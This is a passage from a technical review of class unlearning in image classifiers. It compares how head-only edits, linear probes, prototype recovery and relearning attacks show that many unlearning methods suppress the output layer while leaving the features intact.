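| Uniform outputs | 68% | 95% | 125% |
| Negated cross-entropy | 82% | 100% | 130% |
| Gradient collision | 39% | 68% | 80% |

Even gradient collision, the best loss, leaves a free rider with most of the benefit on new tasks. It removed about three fifths of the benefit on the source task but only a third on STL-10 and a fifth on SVHN. This would probably disappoint a company that worries about unknown future uses of its network.

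However, the target-only network may be too strict a standard. It got 35.12% on CIFAR-10 because 500 images are too few to learn good features from. A network that classifies 70% of CIFAR-10 correctly needs features for shapes, textures and parts of animals, and some of these will also help with CIFAR-100, even if the network learned them only from CIFAR-10. A better control would be a network that reached about 70% by training on many more CIFAR-10 images, without training on CIFAR-100. Its piggyback accuracy would probably be well above 27.67%, which would make gradient collision look closer to complete removal.

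The supplement gives one example without this overlap, in which Koh and colleagues distilled a trained network into a new one with random weights. Piggyback accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 39.31 points, nearly to the target-only network's level, but the new network's accuracy on the target task was only 3.98 points higher than the target-only network's.

After disposal with any of the three simple losses, the network was a better starting point for learning SVHN's house numbers than it was before disposal. It was also better than the network straight after pre-training, which reached 60.82%. The unlearned networks can hardly have retained more knowledge of CIFAR-100 than that network had, so something else must have raised their scores. The 90 extra passes through the data during disposal may have made the features more generally adaptable. Piggyback accuracy on a distant task measures how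 good the weights are as a starting point, and leftover source knowledge is only one thing that affects this.

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* reduces this problem by choosing new tasks whose classes resemble the forgotten ones, because transfer to such tasks depends more directly on the features that should have been removed. For example, a network that has forgotten wolves and foxes should lose more of its advantage on dog breeds than on house numbers.

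### Which layers changed

Koh and colleagues interpret the results for the simple losses as a disrupted classification layer on top of an intact feature extractor. Their experiments support a weaker conclusion, because the three simple losses lowered piggyback accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 7 to 14 points, which wouldn't have happened if the features had stayed exactly the same. All four losses could change every layer, unlike the BiasShift edit, which changes a single constant.

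Koh and colleagues also repeated the experiments with the simple losses with the source head frozen, so that only the feature extractor could change. The trade-off between target accuracy and piggyback accuracy was similar to before. They infer that the losses affect only the few highest layers that are free to change. If so, protecting the last layer does not help, because training produces a similar shortcut in the layers just below it. But piggyback learning retrains the whole network, so it can't show which layers were damaged. Later researchers tested the effect of changing only the head, using single classes.

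### Membership attacks on the same networks

Koh and colleagues also ran white-box membership inference attacks for the source training data. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. They reported the average over four attacks and, separately, the result for the one that uses intermediate features and gradients together.

| Network | Average of four attacks (%) | Attack on features and gradients (%) |
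|---|---|---|
| Before disposal | 64.84 | 65.29 |
| Random labels | 50.80 | 51.49 |
| Uniform outputs | 51.32 | 53.14 |
| Negated cross-entropy | 52.40 | 56.93 |
| Gradient collision | 50.44 | 50.52 |

On average, the attacks did little better than guessing against any of the unlearned networks. Results differed more between networks for the attack on features and gradients, which did best against the network unlearned with negated cross-entropy. That network also recovered best. Koh and colleagues attribute gradient collision's low score to its direct effect on hidden layers.

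A low score in these attacks doesn't mean that the source task is gone, either. Against the target-only network, which had never seen a CIFAR-100 image, the attack on features and gradients was right 50.59% of the time. The figure for gradient collision was practically the same, at 50.52%, yet after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 the two networks were 15.90 points apart in accuracy. The attack tests whether particular images were in the training data, and a network can lose every trace of whether it was trained on one wolf photograph and still have features that work very well for wolves.

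### How much depends on the fine-tuning

Piggyback accuracy depends on the training recipe as well as the network. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned for 30 passes through the data using stochastic gradient descent with an initial learning rate of 0.01. Someone piggybacking on the network can try other settings and keep the best, so a low result from one recipe is only a lower limit on the accuracy they could recover.

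The size of the gaps between networks also depends on the amount of data. Koh and colleagues varied it from 1% to 100% of CIFAR-100 and from 0.01% to 100% of SVHN. On CIFAR-100 the ranking of the networks never changed, which is good evidence that their choice of 10% didn't decide the outcome. The differences shrank as the share approached 100%, because with all the data even a network trained from scratch can learn the task. The test therefore works best when data are scarce.

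Ding, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Non-transferable Pruning*, criticise earlier work on a closely related problem for using a fixed amount of fine-tuning data. They want a network that works well on a permitted task but is useless as a starting point for a forbidden one. Their measure includes the from-scratch control and all the data sizes at once:

1. Fine-tune the protected network on samples of the forbidden task, from very small to large.
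2. Train a second network from random weights on each of the same samples.
3. Plot both accuracies against sample size on a logarithmic scale and take the area between the two curves.

A positive area means that the protected network is a better starting point than random weights, and a negative area means that it is a worse one. Ding and colleagues report an average of −0.54 for their method, which sets selected weights to zero. They also point out that the loss on the forbidden task can be large either because the network maps its features to the wrong classes or because the features don't distinguish the classes. Only the second makes fine-tuning much harder, so they add a term to their training loss that draws the forbidden classes together in feature space.

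The fine-tuning recipe also includes the choice of optimiser. *SOPHON* (2024), which tries to make networks resist fine-tuning on restricted tasks, tests three fine-tuning methods and five optimisers with various learning rates and batch sizes. This is a much tougher test than a single recipe, though it can't cover everything an attacker might try.

### A loss that acts on gradients, and a test that uses them

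The gradient collision loss changes the gradients on source images so that learning one of them doesn't help with the rest. Piggyback accuracy measures how well gradient descent learns from source images. A model could relearn slowly or poorly even if it had kept the information, so some of the improvement might come from making training harder and not from removing information.

Two results in the supplement make this worry more serious. In one experiment, Koh and colleagues divided each gradient by its length, so that the loss could change only the angles between gradients. This version did worse than all three simple losses. They conclude that penalising gradient length is important to the method. But shorter gradients also mean smaller steps at a given learning rate, so a free rider might recover more just by raising the learning rate.

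The second experiment used CIFAR-100 as both source and target task and trained with ordinary cross-entropy plus some gradient collision. All the networks still classified every training image correctly. With the highest weight on gradient collision, λ = 0.15, test accuracy fell from 76.13% to 71.12%, and a measure of how sharply the loss curves around the final weights rose from 66.2 to 314.4. Gradient collision can therefore make the loss surface much more sharply curved without making the network forget any training labels, at least when cross-entropy also trains it to predict them. Sharp curvature often makes gradient descent harder to tune.

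Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, make this connection explicit for a later measure. They add up a network's remaining error over the whole course of relearning and call the total the relearning convergence delay. For gradient descent on a convex loss, they prove that

delay ≤ condition number × (current loss − lowest possible loss)

The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss, and a high value makes gradient descent slow. The bound can therefore grow either because the network does badly on the forgotten data or because the loss has become harder to minimise. The unlearning method aims to increase the delay, so its success by this measure, like that of gradient collision, could have either cause.

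This doesn't make the result of Koh and colleagues an artefact, because the gradient collision network also did worse than the others when fine-tuned on STL-10 and SVHN, which involves different images and new heads. Its features may have become less useful, or its weights may have become a generally poor starting point for training. Freezing the feature extractor and training only a new head would separate the two explanations, since the gradients inside the feature extractor would no longer matter.

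Testing by reuse has not replaced accuracy in the usual evaluations. Huang, Foo and Liu (2024), in *Learning to Unlearn for Robust Machine Unlearning*, cite Koh and colleagues but judge their own method by accuracy on the forget, retain and test data, by membership inference and by run time. After unlearning 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, their network came within one percentage point of a retrained one on all three accuracy measures and on membership inference.

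## Last-layer changes that pass the standard tests of class unlearning

Jeon and colleagues built a method called head distillation to check the usual tests of unlearning. It changes only the head, so it can't remove anything from the features. If it still scores as well as serious unlearning methods, the tests don't distinguish suppression from forgetting.

### Head distillation

The procedure has four steps:

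1. Copy the original network and freeze the feature extractor, so that training can change only the head.
2. Run all the training images through the original network, including those of the unwanted class k.
3. Set the score of class k to minus infinity and apply softmax. The resulting probabilities are the targets.
4. Train the new head to reproduce the targets by minimising the KL divergence.

If the original network gives class i the probability p_i, the targets are

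t_k = 0 and t_i = p_i / (1 − p_k) for every other class i

Suppose the original network gives a frog image 90% for "frog", 6% for "cat", 3% for "deer" and 1% for "bird". The head then has to learn 60% for "cat", 30% for "deer" and 10% for "bird". On a photograph of a truck, the targets are nearly the same as the old outputs because "frog" already had almost no probability.

One can write down an ideal solution without any training. Leave all the weights alone and lower the constant b_k. If the new head gives class k the probability p'_k, the loss on an image is then

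−log(1 − p'_k)

which approaches zero as b_k falls. This is the BiasShift edit again. Gradient descent may also spread the change over the weights, but head distillation has no way to do more than imitate a mask on one output.

Jeon and colleagues expected the masked outputs to resemble those of a retrained network. They tested this by removing one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and five classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The membership inference score is the percentage of forgotten images that an attack classifies as training images.

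| Measure | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, head distillation | ImageNet-1K, retrained | ImageNet-1K, head distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retain accuracy (%) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.80 | 87.94 |
| Test accuracy (%) | 95.64 | 95.22 | 75.88 | 75.60 |
| Membership inference (%) | 10.64 | 2.05 | 9.41 | 7.12 |
| Run time (minutes) | 154.56 | 0.10 | 2,661.90 | 4.75 |

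On ImageNet-1K, retraining took 44 hours and head distillation took less than five minutes.

They also compared head distillation on CIFAR-10 with five established methods, two of which this report has not yet described. SalUn trains with random labels but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set, and ℓ1-sparse pushes many weights towards zero. The table shows how far each method is from the retrained network on membership inference, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two networks' output probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are equal.

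| Method | Distance on membership inference (points) | Output divergence | Test accuracy (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head distillation | 8.59 | 0.519 | 95.22 | 6.2 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 9.08 | 0.469 | 94.90 | 177.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 10.47 | 0.574 | 95.12 | 386.3 |
| SalUn | 10.63 | 0.731 | 95.42 | 212.4 |
| Random labels | 10.64 | 0.788 | 95.66 | 185.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.73 | 0.591 | 93.10 | 240.1 |

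Head distillation comes first on membership inference, second on output divergence and first on speed by a wide margin. It leads on membership inference only because the other five methods are even further from the retrained network (2.05% against 10.64%). In a larger comparison of thirteen methods, three came closer than head distillation on CIFAR-10 and five did on ImageNet-1K. The result shows that a method which certainly forgot nothing can rank in the upper half of the field, though not that a new head can imitate retraining perfectly.

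Head distillation also did well when the aim was to forget individual images, 500 from each class of CIFAR-10. It scored 77.47% on membership inference, and only one of ten other methods came closer to the retrained network's 75.12%. This time, however, test accuracy was noticeably lower, at 92.80% instead of 95.26%.

### Earlier methods that left the features alone openly

Head-level unlearning is older than these experiments. In 2020, Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer proposed linear filtration, which deletes a class by applying a linear transformation to the classifier's scores. Hatami and colleagues cite this work as the origin of the logit masking in their comparison, and they say that masking does not change the features.

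Masking also passes other output tests. Hatami and colleagues attacked each network with small changes to the images, calculated to cause errors. Under a one-step attack, accuracy on the retained classes was 82.02% for the masked network and 80.18% for the retrained network. Under a stronger, multi-step attack, it was 65.22% and 66.21%. Both networks had a forget accuracy of zero under both attacks.

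Other methods freeze the early layers and change several of the later ones. Goel and colleagues proposed two in 2022. One fine-tunes the last k layers on the retain set, and the other retrains them from random weights. With k = 10, the fine-tuning version came closest of the thirteen methods to the retrained network in membership inference on CIFAR-10, at 11.61%. In an 18-layer network this changes far more than the head, so it may well remove some information, though the early layers stay unchanged.

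### Established methods with a frozen feature extractor

Head distillation is a purpose-built trick. Gao and colleagues asked whether ordinary unlearning methods also work when they can change only the head. They ran seven methods twice, once on the whole network and once on the head alone, and averaged over different choices of forgotten classes. Two of the methods need an introduction:

- **SCRUB** trains the network to copy the original's outputs on the retain set and to depart from them on the forget set.
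- **SVD** uses no gradient training. It estimates which directions in feature space are typical of the forgotten class and suppresses them in the weights.

Each cell below gives the accuracy in per cent for the whole network, then for the head alone.

| Method | CIFAR-10, one class: retain | CIFAR-10, one class: forget | CIFAR-100, ten classes: retain | CIFAR-100, ten classes: forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
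| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 94.26 / 93.20 | 47.67 / 0.00 | 74.53 / 73.51 | 64.96 / 0.00 |
| NegGrad+ | 92.85 / 93.08 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 70.80 / 66.85 | 0.28 / 0.00 |
| Random labels | 92.93 / 93.39 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 72.19 / 74.09 | 0.00 / 2.32 |
| SalUn | 93.19 / 93.38 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 72.92 / 73.98 | 0.06 / 4.18 |
| SVD | 92.02 / 93.53 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 73.10 / 74.13 | 55.56 / 50.56 |
| SCRUB | 91.37 / 93.12 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 74.56 / 74.01 | 0.32 / 0.00 |
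| UNSIR | 91.84 / 94.48 | 0.48 / 0.00 | 73.58 / 74.27 | 14.58 / 0.52 |

When unlearning one class of CIFAR-10, all seven methods reach practically zero forget accuracy by changing the head alone, and six of them have higher retain accuracy than when they change the whole network. The advantage is small for most methods, and often smaller than the variation between classes.

The exceptions are mostly in the harder settings. SVD fails to remove several classes whether it changes the whole network or only the head. With three classes of CIFAR-10, forget accuracy was 57.43% after changing the whole network and 68.45% after changing the head. NegGrad+ restricted to the head loses about four points of retain accuracy on ten classes of CIFAR-100, and the results vary widely between sets of classes. On single classes of CIFAR-100, SCRUB restricted to the head left an average forget accuracy of 5.00%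 with a standard deviation of 9.01, so it must have worked much better on some classes than on others.

Fine-tuning on the retain set shows the problem most clearly. The network still classified 47.67% of the forgotten class correctly when every layer could change, but none of it when only the head could. By forget accuracy, head-only training succeeded completely and full training failed, even though head-only training left every feature intact. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that full training can lower the loss by improving the features of the kept classes, while a head on fixed features has fewer ways to do so besides lowering the missing class's scores.

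A head-only run would be a control for any new method that would take little compute. If the full method scores no better than its head-only version, its scores are not evidence that the features changed.

### What happens when every layer can change

These experiments prove that changing only the head is enough to pass the tests, but not that a method with access to all layers also relies on the head. The learning curve for airplanes suggests that such a method does, at least for random labels, since forget accuracy collapsed within a few iterations while the features stayed usable.

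The misalignment between the forgotten class's weights and its mean is further evidence, but the distance alone doesn't show which moved. With SalUn, it was probably the weights. After SalUn removed one class of CIFAR-10, the nearest-mean rule, which doesn't use the head, still classified 93.70% of that class correctly, compared with 93.99% before. With NegGrad+, the features had moved too. A retrained network would probably also have a large distance, because nothing in its training pulls the missing class's weights towards that class's mean. Misalignment can therefore help explain how a method works, but it is a poor measure of whether the method has failed.

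Gao and colleagues then prevented misalignment by replacing the trained head with one calculated from the features. At the start of each pass through the data, they took the mean feature vector of each class, subtracted the overall mean, scaled the result to length one and used it as that class's weights. They kept this head fixed for the rest of the pass while the unlearning method trained the feature extractor. The table shows forget accuracy in per cent for one class of CIFAR-10.

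| Method | Ordinary head | Head tied to the class means |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.00 | 80.70 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 78.07 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 54.50 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 33.78 |
| UNSIR | 0.48 | 12.91 |

No method reaches zero accuracy on the forgotten images any more. Random labels and SalUn, which had looked perfect, now leave about four fifths of those images correctly classified, even though Gao and colleagues used a learning rate twenty times as high as for the ordinary head. NegGrad+ and UNSIR used the same learning rate and number of passes in both versions, so their increases in accuracy are easier to attribute to the head.

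With this kind of head, however, the right target for accuracy on the forgotten class is a retrained network's 47.06%, not zero. The head always contains up-to-date weights for the forgotten class, so the nearest-mean rule can recognise some of that class even from the features of a network that was never trained on it. By that standard, random labels and SalUn forget far too little, NegGrad+ comes close, and SCRUB and UNSIR forget more than retraining does. This is good evidence that random labels and SalUn normally rely on the head to reach zero accuracy. It is weaker evidence about SCRUB and UNSIR, because the fixed head may have forced them to change features they would otherwise have left alone.

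Hatami and colleagues found strongly negative constants after several methods, another clue that these methods may suppress the forgotten class in the last layer. Their own method, DAMP, removes directions specific to that class from the weights at several depths and leaves the constants unchanged. When they gave the finished network the same shift in its constants as the retrained one, neither accuracy changed, so the constants don't explain DAMP's result. The head could still contribute, because DAMP also edits the head's weights, and those can suppress a class on their own. Researchers would have to undo only that edit to test this.

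### The same comparison on ImageNet-1K

Ten classes and small photographs are an easy setting. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* repeats the comparison of full and last-layer unlearning on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50 and 100 randomly chosen classes to forget. It summarises accuracy in one score:

(1 − gap on forget set) × (1 − gap on retain set) × (1 − gap on forgotten test classes) × (1 − gap on kept test classes)

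Each gap is the difference between the unlearned network's accuracy and the retrained network's, so a perfect match scores 1. For most methods, the full and last-layer versions had similar scores and features. The study concludes that the methods mainly modify the last layer.

Feature similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. A network that differs from the original only in its last layer has exactly the original's features, so comparing it with the full method's network measures how closely the full method's features match the original's. The retrained network's features are also close to the original's, with a similarity of 88%, because it learns most of the same features from the 900 remaining classes.

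Pseudo-labelling is a better example. It gives each forgotten image the label of the kept class that the original network ranks highest, then trains the network on these labels. The method resembles head distillation, but it uses one label instead of a full set of probabilities and can change all layers. Forget accuracy fell to 1.0%, and test accuracy on the kept classes was 76.9%, slightly above the retrained network's 75.6%.

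The study tested the features without the head by classifying photographs from other datasets according to their five nearest neighbours in feature space. On household and office objects from the Office-Home dataset, accuracy was 80.3% for both the original network and the pseudo-labelled one, and 77.3% for the retrained one. On 200 species of birds, the figures were 43.4%, 43.3% and 36.9% respectively. Retraining without the 100 classes made the features noticeably less useful for birds, whereas pseudo-labelling lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, even though the feature extractor was not frozen.

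The study calls this shortcut learning, meaning that training finds the easiest solution that satisfies the loss. Adding Nesterov momentum, a standard way of speeding up gradient descent, made almost no difference to pseudo-labelling. This fits the view that the loss itself needs to change, but the result covers only one optimiser and one method, so a better optimiser might still find a different solution.

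### Methods that wreck the features

Some methods instead remove too much. In the same ImageNet-1K experiment, gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn destroyed much of what the network had learned, including about the classes it was meant to keep.

| Network | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Nearest-neighbour accuracy on birds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 80.1 | 43.4 |
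| Retrained | 0.0 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| Random labels | 6.3 | 14.3 | 8.0 |
| SalUn | 10.4 | 19.7 | 8.0 |

Because the bird test doesn't use the head, a damaged last layer can't explain the collapse. The study suggests that gradient ascent causes the collapse because its loss has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing the weights further. That can't be the whole explanation, because the loss for random labels has a lower limit. A likelier common cause seems to be that all three methods trained on the forget set alone, with nothing to protect the other 900 classes. The number of classes removed probably matters too, since test accuracy stayed at 75.23% when Jeon and colleagues used random labels to remove only five classes from ImageNet-1K.

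SCRUB does use the retain set, but it forgot too little in one test and lost the retained classes in another. With 300 random classes to forget, its forget accuracy was still 55.6%. With the 100 classes most similar to those in Office-Home, its retain accuracy fell to 0.1%.

An unlearning method's name doesn't reliably indicate how it changes the features. SalUn left them almost unchanged in one experiment and severely damaged them in another, and retain accuracy detects only the second case.

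### Why membership inference doesn't help

Membership inference sounds like a deeper test than accuracy, but the common version reads the same outputs. Jeon and colleagues describe how it works. They train a small classifier on equal numbers of retained training images and test images, so that it learns to tell the two groups apart. Then they apply it to the forget set and count how many images it takes for training images. Its only input is the entropy of the network's output probabilities:

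H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K)

Entropy is low when the network's prediction is confident, as it usually is on images it trained on. A new head can raise the entropy without any forgetting. In the frog example, the original probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1% have an entropy of about 0.41. After head distillation, the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, with an entropy of about 0.90. The higher entropy makes the attack more likely to classify the frog image as one the network never trained on.

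Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same limitation. It compares the output probabilities f_u and f_r of the unlearned and retrained networks with their average m:

½ KL(f_u ‖ m) + ½ KL(f_r ‖ m)

The features don't appear in this formula either, so adding such tests to the scorecard only gives a more detailed picture of the outputs.

In the ImageNet-1K experiment, the attack score is the percentage of forgotten images that the attack classifies as unseen, so the retrained network scores 100%. Gradient ascent scored 98% and pseudo-labelling 99%, although one of these networks had lost most of its useful features and the other had kept nearly all of them.

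White-box attacks, which read activations or gradients inside the network, could in principle detect leftover features, but they were unreliable when Jeon and colleagues tried them on single forgotten classes. On CIFAR-10, an attack on the activations succeeded on 99.98% of the forgotten images with the original network and 94.89% with the retrained one. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 53.13% and 52.87%, so the attack could hardly distinguish a network that had trained on the class from one that hadn't. Yet it succeeded on 93.20% with a CIFAR-100 network unlearned with random labels, far more than with the original network, which had forgotten nothing.

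## Training a new head on frozen features

Training a new head is a more direct way to look for leftover features than a membership attack. The new head is usually a linear probe, a single linear layer trained on features that stay fixed. To test an unlearned network, a researcher:

1. freezes the feature extractor h and discards the head g,
2. runs labelled training images of all classes through h, including the forgotten ones,
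3. trains new weights W and constants b to predict the labels from the features,
4. measures the new head's accuracy on test images of the forgotten classes.

The third step minimises

average over training images of CE( W h(x) + b, y )

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and y the correct label. Because h doesn't change, this is ordinary logistic regression. The loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The old head plays no part in the procedure, so a shifted constant or a reversed row of weights has no effect on the result.

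The nearest-mean rule also works as a probe. It needs labelled images only to calculate the class means.

### Forgetting by accident

Researchers used probes this way in continual learning before they applied them to unlearning. In continual learning, a network trains on a series of tasks, and its accuracy on the early ones often collapses. Nobody is trying to remove what the network learned, so this setting shows how accuracy can fall without a matching loss of features in ordinary training.

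*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari et al., 2022) illustrates the problem using a network with one feature extractor and a separate head for each task. Shuffling the order of the features gives every head the wrong inputs, so accuracy collapses. No information is lost, though, because shuffling the heads' weights in the same way restores the accuracy. The paper therefore measures "representation forgetting", the difference between the old-task accuracy of a probe (a new head trained on the frozen features) before and after the network learns a new task.

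In one experiment, a ResNet was trained on two tasks split from CIFAR-10, one after the other. Its accuracy on the first task fell about 21 points, from 85% to 63.64%, while the accuracy of a linear probe fell 5.72 points, from 85.82% to 80.10%. By this measure, about three quarters of the apparent forgetting was a mismatch between the features and the old head.

The probe also changes how methods compare. On ten successive tasks from CIFAR-100, plain fine-tuning ended with 20.8% accuracy on the first task. Experience replay, which keeps training on stored images of old tasks, ended with 61.3% when it stored 20 images per class. With new heads, the figures were 64.8% and 76.0%, so the gap shrank from 40.5 points to 11.2. Making the network four times as wide hardly changed the accuracy of plain fine-tuning (21.2%) but raised its accuracy with a new head from 64.8% to 70.5%, a benefit that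 would be missed without the probe.

Trivedi and Melwani (2026) report a more extreme case in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten tasks of ten classes each, after which its accuracy on the first task was 0%. A new linear head trained on the frozen features reached 41.5%, which is 75.7% of the original 54.8%. The exact share is uncertain because another of their tables lists the original accuracy as 63.0%, which would make the share 66%. In either case, 41.5% is far above the 10% expected from guessing.

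They conclude that the network kept most of its knowledge but lost access to it. This goes further than the evidence, because they didn't test a network trained only on the other nine tasks, which might also have learned features that suit the first. One of their own results supports this possibility, since a probe on the first block of layers improved from 64.5% to 66.7% while the network was learning the nine later tasks. Those tasks contained no images from the first one, so the improvement must have come from better general features.

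### Recovering classes after unlearning

For deliberate unlearning, the retrained model is a suitable comparison. The table gives percentage accuracy on the forgotten class after Gao and colleagues removed one class of CIFAR-10, averaged over different choices of class.

| Network | Own head | Linear probe | Nearest-mean rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 93.99 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 93.70 |
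| Random labels | 0.00 | 92.49 | 80.25 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 47.67 | 89.71 | 89.63 |
| UNSIR | 0.48 | 85.29 | 62.72 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 77.35 | 47.06 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 | 55.30 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 52.00 |
| SVD | 0.00 | 61.80 | 34.54 |

Six unlearning methods have practically the same forget accuracy, but their probe accuracies range from 61.80% to 92.57%. SalUn and random labels left nearly everything a linear head needs. SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD left less than a retrained network has, at least by this test. (Features learned from other classes also help with a new one, which is why the retrained network scores so high.)

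The evidence is stronger when the network has to forget more classes. For 20 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, the probe reached 66.08% with the original network and 30.36% with the retrained one. With the seven unlearning methods it reached between 54.68% and 63.82%, so every method left the classes much easier to recover than retraining did. For ten classes of CIFAR-100, the probe's accuracy was again lowest with the retrained network, at 60.94%, but it was only 1.38 points higher with NegGrad+.

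*FG-OrIU* (2026) reports similar results for incremental unlearning, in which deletion requests arrive one after another. New heads trained on all the data recovered 15% to 70% of the original performance on the forgotten classes, depending on which existing unlearning method was used. A new head also easily recovered the classes after a trivial method that sets the original head's weights for those classes to zero.

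### Recovery from five images

A linear probe normally trains on all the available images of the forgotten class. Prototype recovery, which Ha, Park and Yoon introduced as an attack, needs only a few. It averages the features of, say, five images to get a prototype of the class, then classifies other images by how close their features are to it.

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* applies both tests to the same networks. The table shows the percentage of forgotten images recovered, averaged over ten classes.

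| Network | CIFAR-10, linear probe | CIFAR-10, five images | CIFAR-100, linear probe | CIFAR-100, five images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 98.0 | 93.2 | 92.5 | 25.5 |
| Retrained | 91.8 | 41.5 | 87.4 | 25.5 |

On CIFAR-10, SalUn and retraining are only 6.2 points apart with a linear probe but 51.7 points apart with five images. The five-image test is weaker but more informative here, because a probe with plenty of labelled images can learn the class even from the features of a network that never trained on it. Five images are enough only if the class already forms a compact group, which it usually does if the original network learned the class and unlearning left that group intact.

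On CIFAR-100 the opposite happens. Prototype recovery gives the same result for SalUn and retraining, only slightly above the 22.4% for an untrained network with random weights. The original network reached 67.9%, so SalUn did change the features considerably, but the linear probe still recovered 92.5% of the forgotten images. Someone who ran only prototype recovery would miss this and conclude that SalUn had worked as well as retraining.

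A further experiment in the same study explains how this can happen. It froze the last block of layers and the head, so that unlearning could change only the earlier layers. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4%, which confirms Koh and colleagues' finding, from freezing the source head, that protecting the head does not prevent suppression. On CIFAR-100 the linear probe reached 92.2%, almost the same as with SalUn, but prototype recovery rose from 25.5% to 59.0%. Changes to the last block had therefore spread the class out or moved it closer to others without making it harder for a linear head to separate. An unlearning method can thus match retraining on prototype recovery even though a linear probe still recovers the class just as accurately.

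### Recovery without images of the class

Dehghani and colleagues point out that training the head on labelled images of the forgotten class can teach it a new region for that class even if little of the old structure is left. Their source-free attack, described earlier, uses no real images. It draws artificial feature vectors from a normal distribution and classifies them with the released head. For each kept class, the attack keeps the labels of the vectors with the highest confidence and treats those with the lowest confidence as examples of the forgotten class. It then trains the head on both groups.

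The artificial vectors look nothing like real features. In a ResNet-18, for example, real features are never negative, while half the entries of a random vector are. This matters less than one might expect. By the gradient formula for the head, one small training step on the vectors labelled as forgotten changes the class's average lead over a kept class by approximately

η × (mean of the artificial vectors · mean of the real forgotten features)

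where η is the learning rate. The lead grows if the two means point roughly the same way. Dehghani and colleagues prove this with an extra term for the approximation error, and only for the effect of these vectors in a single step.

They score the result with two quantities. R_f is the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class, and R_r is one minus the loss of accuracy on the kept classes. The relearning score is their harmonic mean:

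RS = 2 R_r R_f / (R_r + R_f)

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a head that labels everything as the forgotten class scores poorly. For DELETE, an unlearning method based on distillation, average accuracy on the forgotten class of CIFAR-10 rose from 0.00% to 95.19%, while accuracy on the kept classes fell from 94.97% to 90.82%. These averages give a score of about 0.96. For the retrained network, accuracy on the forgotten class rose from 0.00% to 32.72%, which gives about 0.49. Since even the retrained network scores above zero, it is still needed as a comparison when no labelled images are used, so Dehghani and colleagues report the difference between the two scores.

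A failed recovery is weak evidence of erasure, as Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge. On Tiny-ImageNet, their source-free test suggests that little of the forgotten class was left. It recovered 39.40% of the class on average from the retrained network, and more than that for only two of the ten unlearning methods. Prototype recovery with five real images found a large difference that this test missed, reaching 4.20% for the retrained network and between 37.0% and 86.2% for the ten methods. After DELETE had removed five classes of CIFAR-100, the source-free test recovered nothing, but prototypes recovered 39.00%.

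Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *One-Point Contraction*, also avoid images of the forgotten class, but they use the original network. They fit a linear map from the unlearned network's features to the original network's features, using images outside the forget set. If the same map also restores the features of the forgotten images, the original head can classify them again. Across 14 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, this restored most of the lost accuracy. The remaining gap to the original is given as "a few percent" in the abstract and 5–15% in the introduction. Jung and colleagues call this "shallow forgetting" because the methods mostly distorted the features in a way that a linear map can reverse. An outsider would rarely have the original network, so the test is more useful to the owner or an auditor.

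### The knowledge retention score and ESC

After probes exposed the problem, researchers began to design unlearning methods that would pass them. In *ESC*, Lee, Park and colleagues turned the linear probe into a benchmark called the knowledge retention score. They report the new head's accuracy on the forgotten data and on the remaining data, along with the harmonic mean of (100 − forget accuracy) and retain accuracy.

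Two results for a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet show why both parts are necessary. Layer attack unlearning had a forget accuracy of 0.00% with its own head, but a new head raised this to 89.33%, close to the original network's 90.50%. After gradient ascent, a new head reached only 1.37% on the forgotten classes, which would be an excellent result if the features still worked for the remaining classes. The new head reached only 0.89% on those, so gradient ascent had destroyed the features.

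ESC itself removes directions from feature space without any training. It collects the features of the forgotten images in a matrix Z_f with one column per image, and splits it by singular value decomposition:

Z_f = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions, sorted by how strongly they occur in the forgotten images. ESC deletes the first few columns and projects all features onto the rest, U_P:

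new features = U_P U_Pᵀ h(x)

A variant called ESC-T learns which individual entries of U to set to zero, in order to delete less. On Tiny-ImageNet, a new head trained on ESC's features reached 0.20% accuracy on the forgotten test images and 88.88% on the others. On CIFAR-10, it reached 8.23% on the forgotten class, compared with 44.40% for a retrained network, so ESC removed more than retraining did.

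However, ESC applies the projection after an unchanged feature extractor, so anyone who holds the weights can skip it and recover the original features. ESC is therefore better suited to an owner who keeps the network and releases only the projected features, as in the face service that Cai and colleagues describe. Even then the protection is incomplete, because Cai and colleagues recovered more of the forgotten classes from ESC's features with a small non-linear network than with a linear probe.

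### Moving a class to the origin

POUR, by Le and colleagues, is a projection method based on neural collapse. The three-class example from earlier shows how such a projection works and why it can fail. Deleting the direction of μ₁ = (1, 0) gives these new class means:

class 1: (0, 0)

class 2: (0, 0.866)

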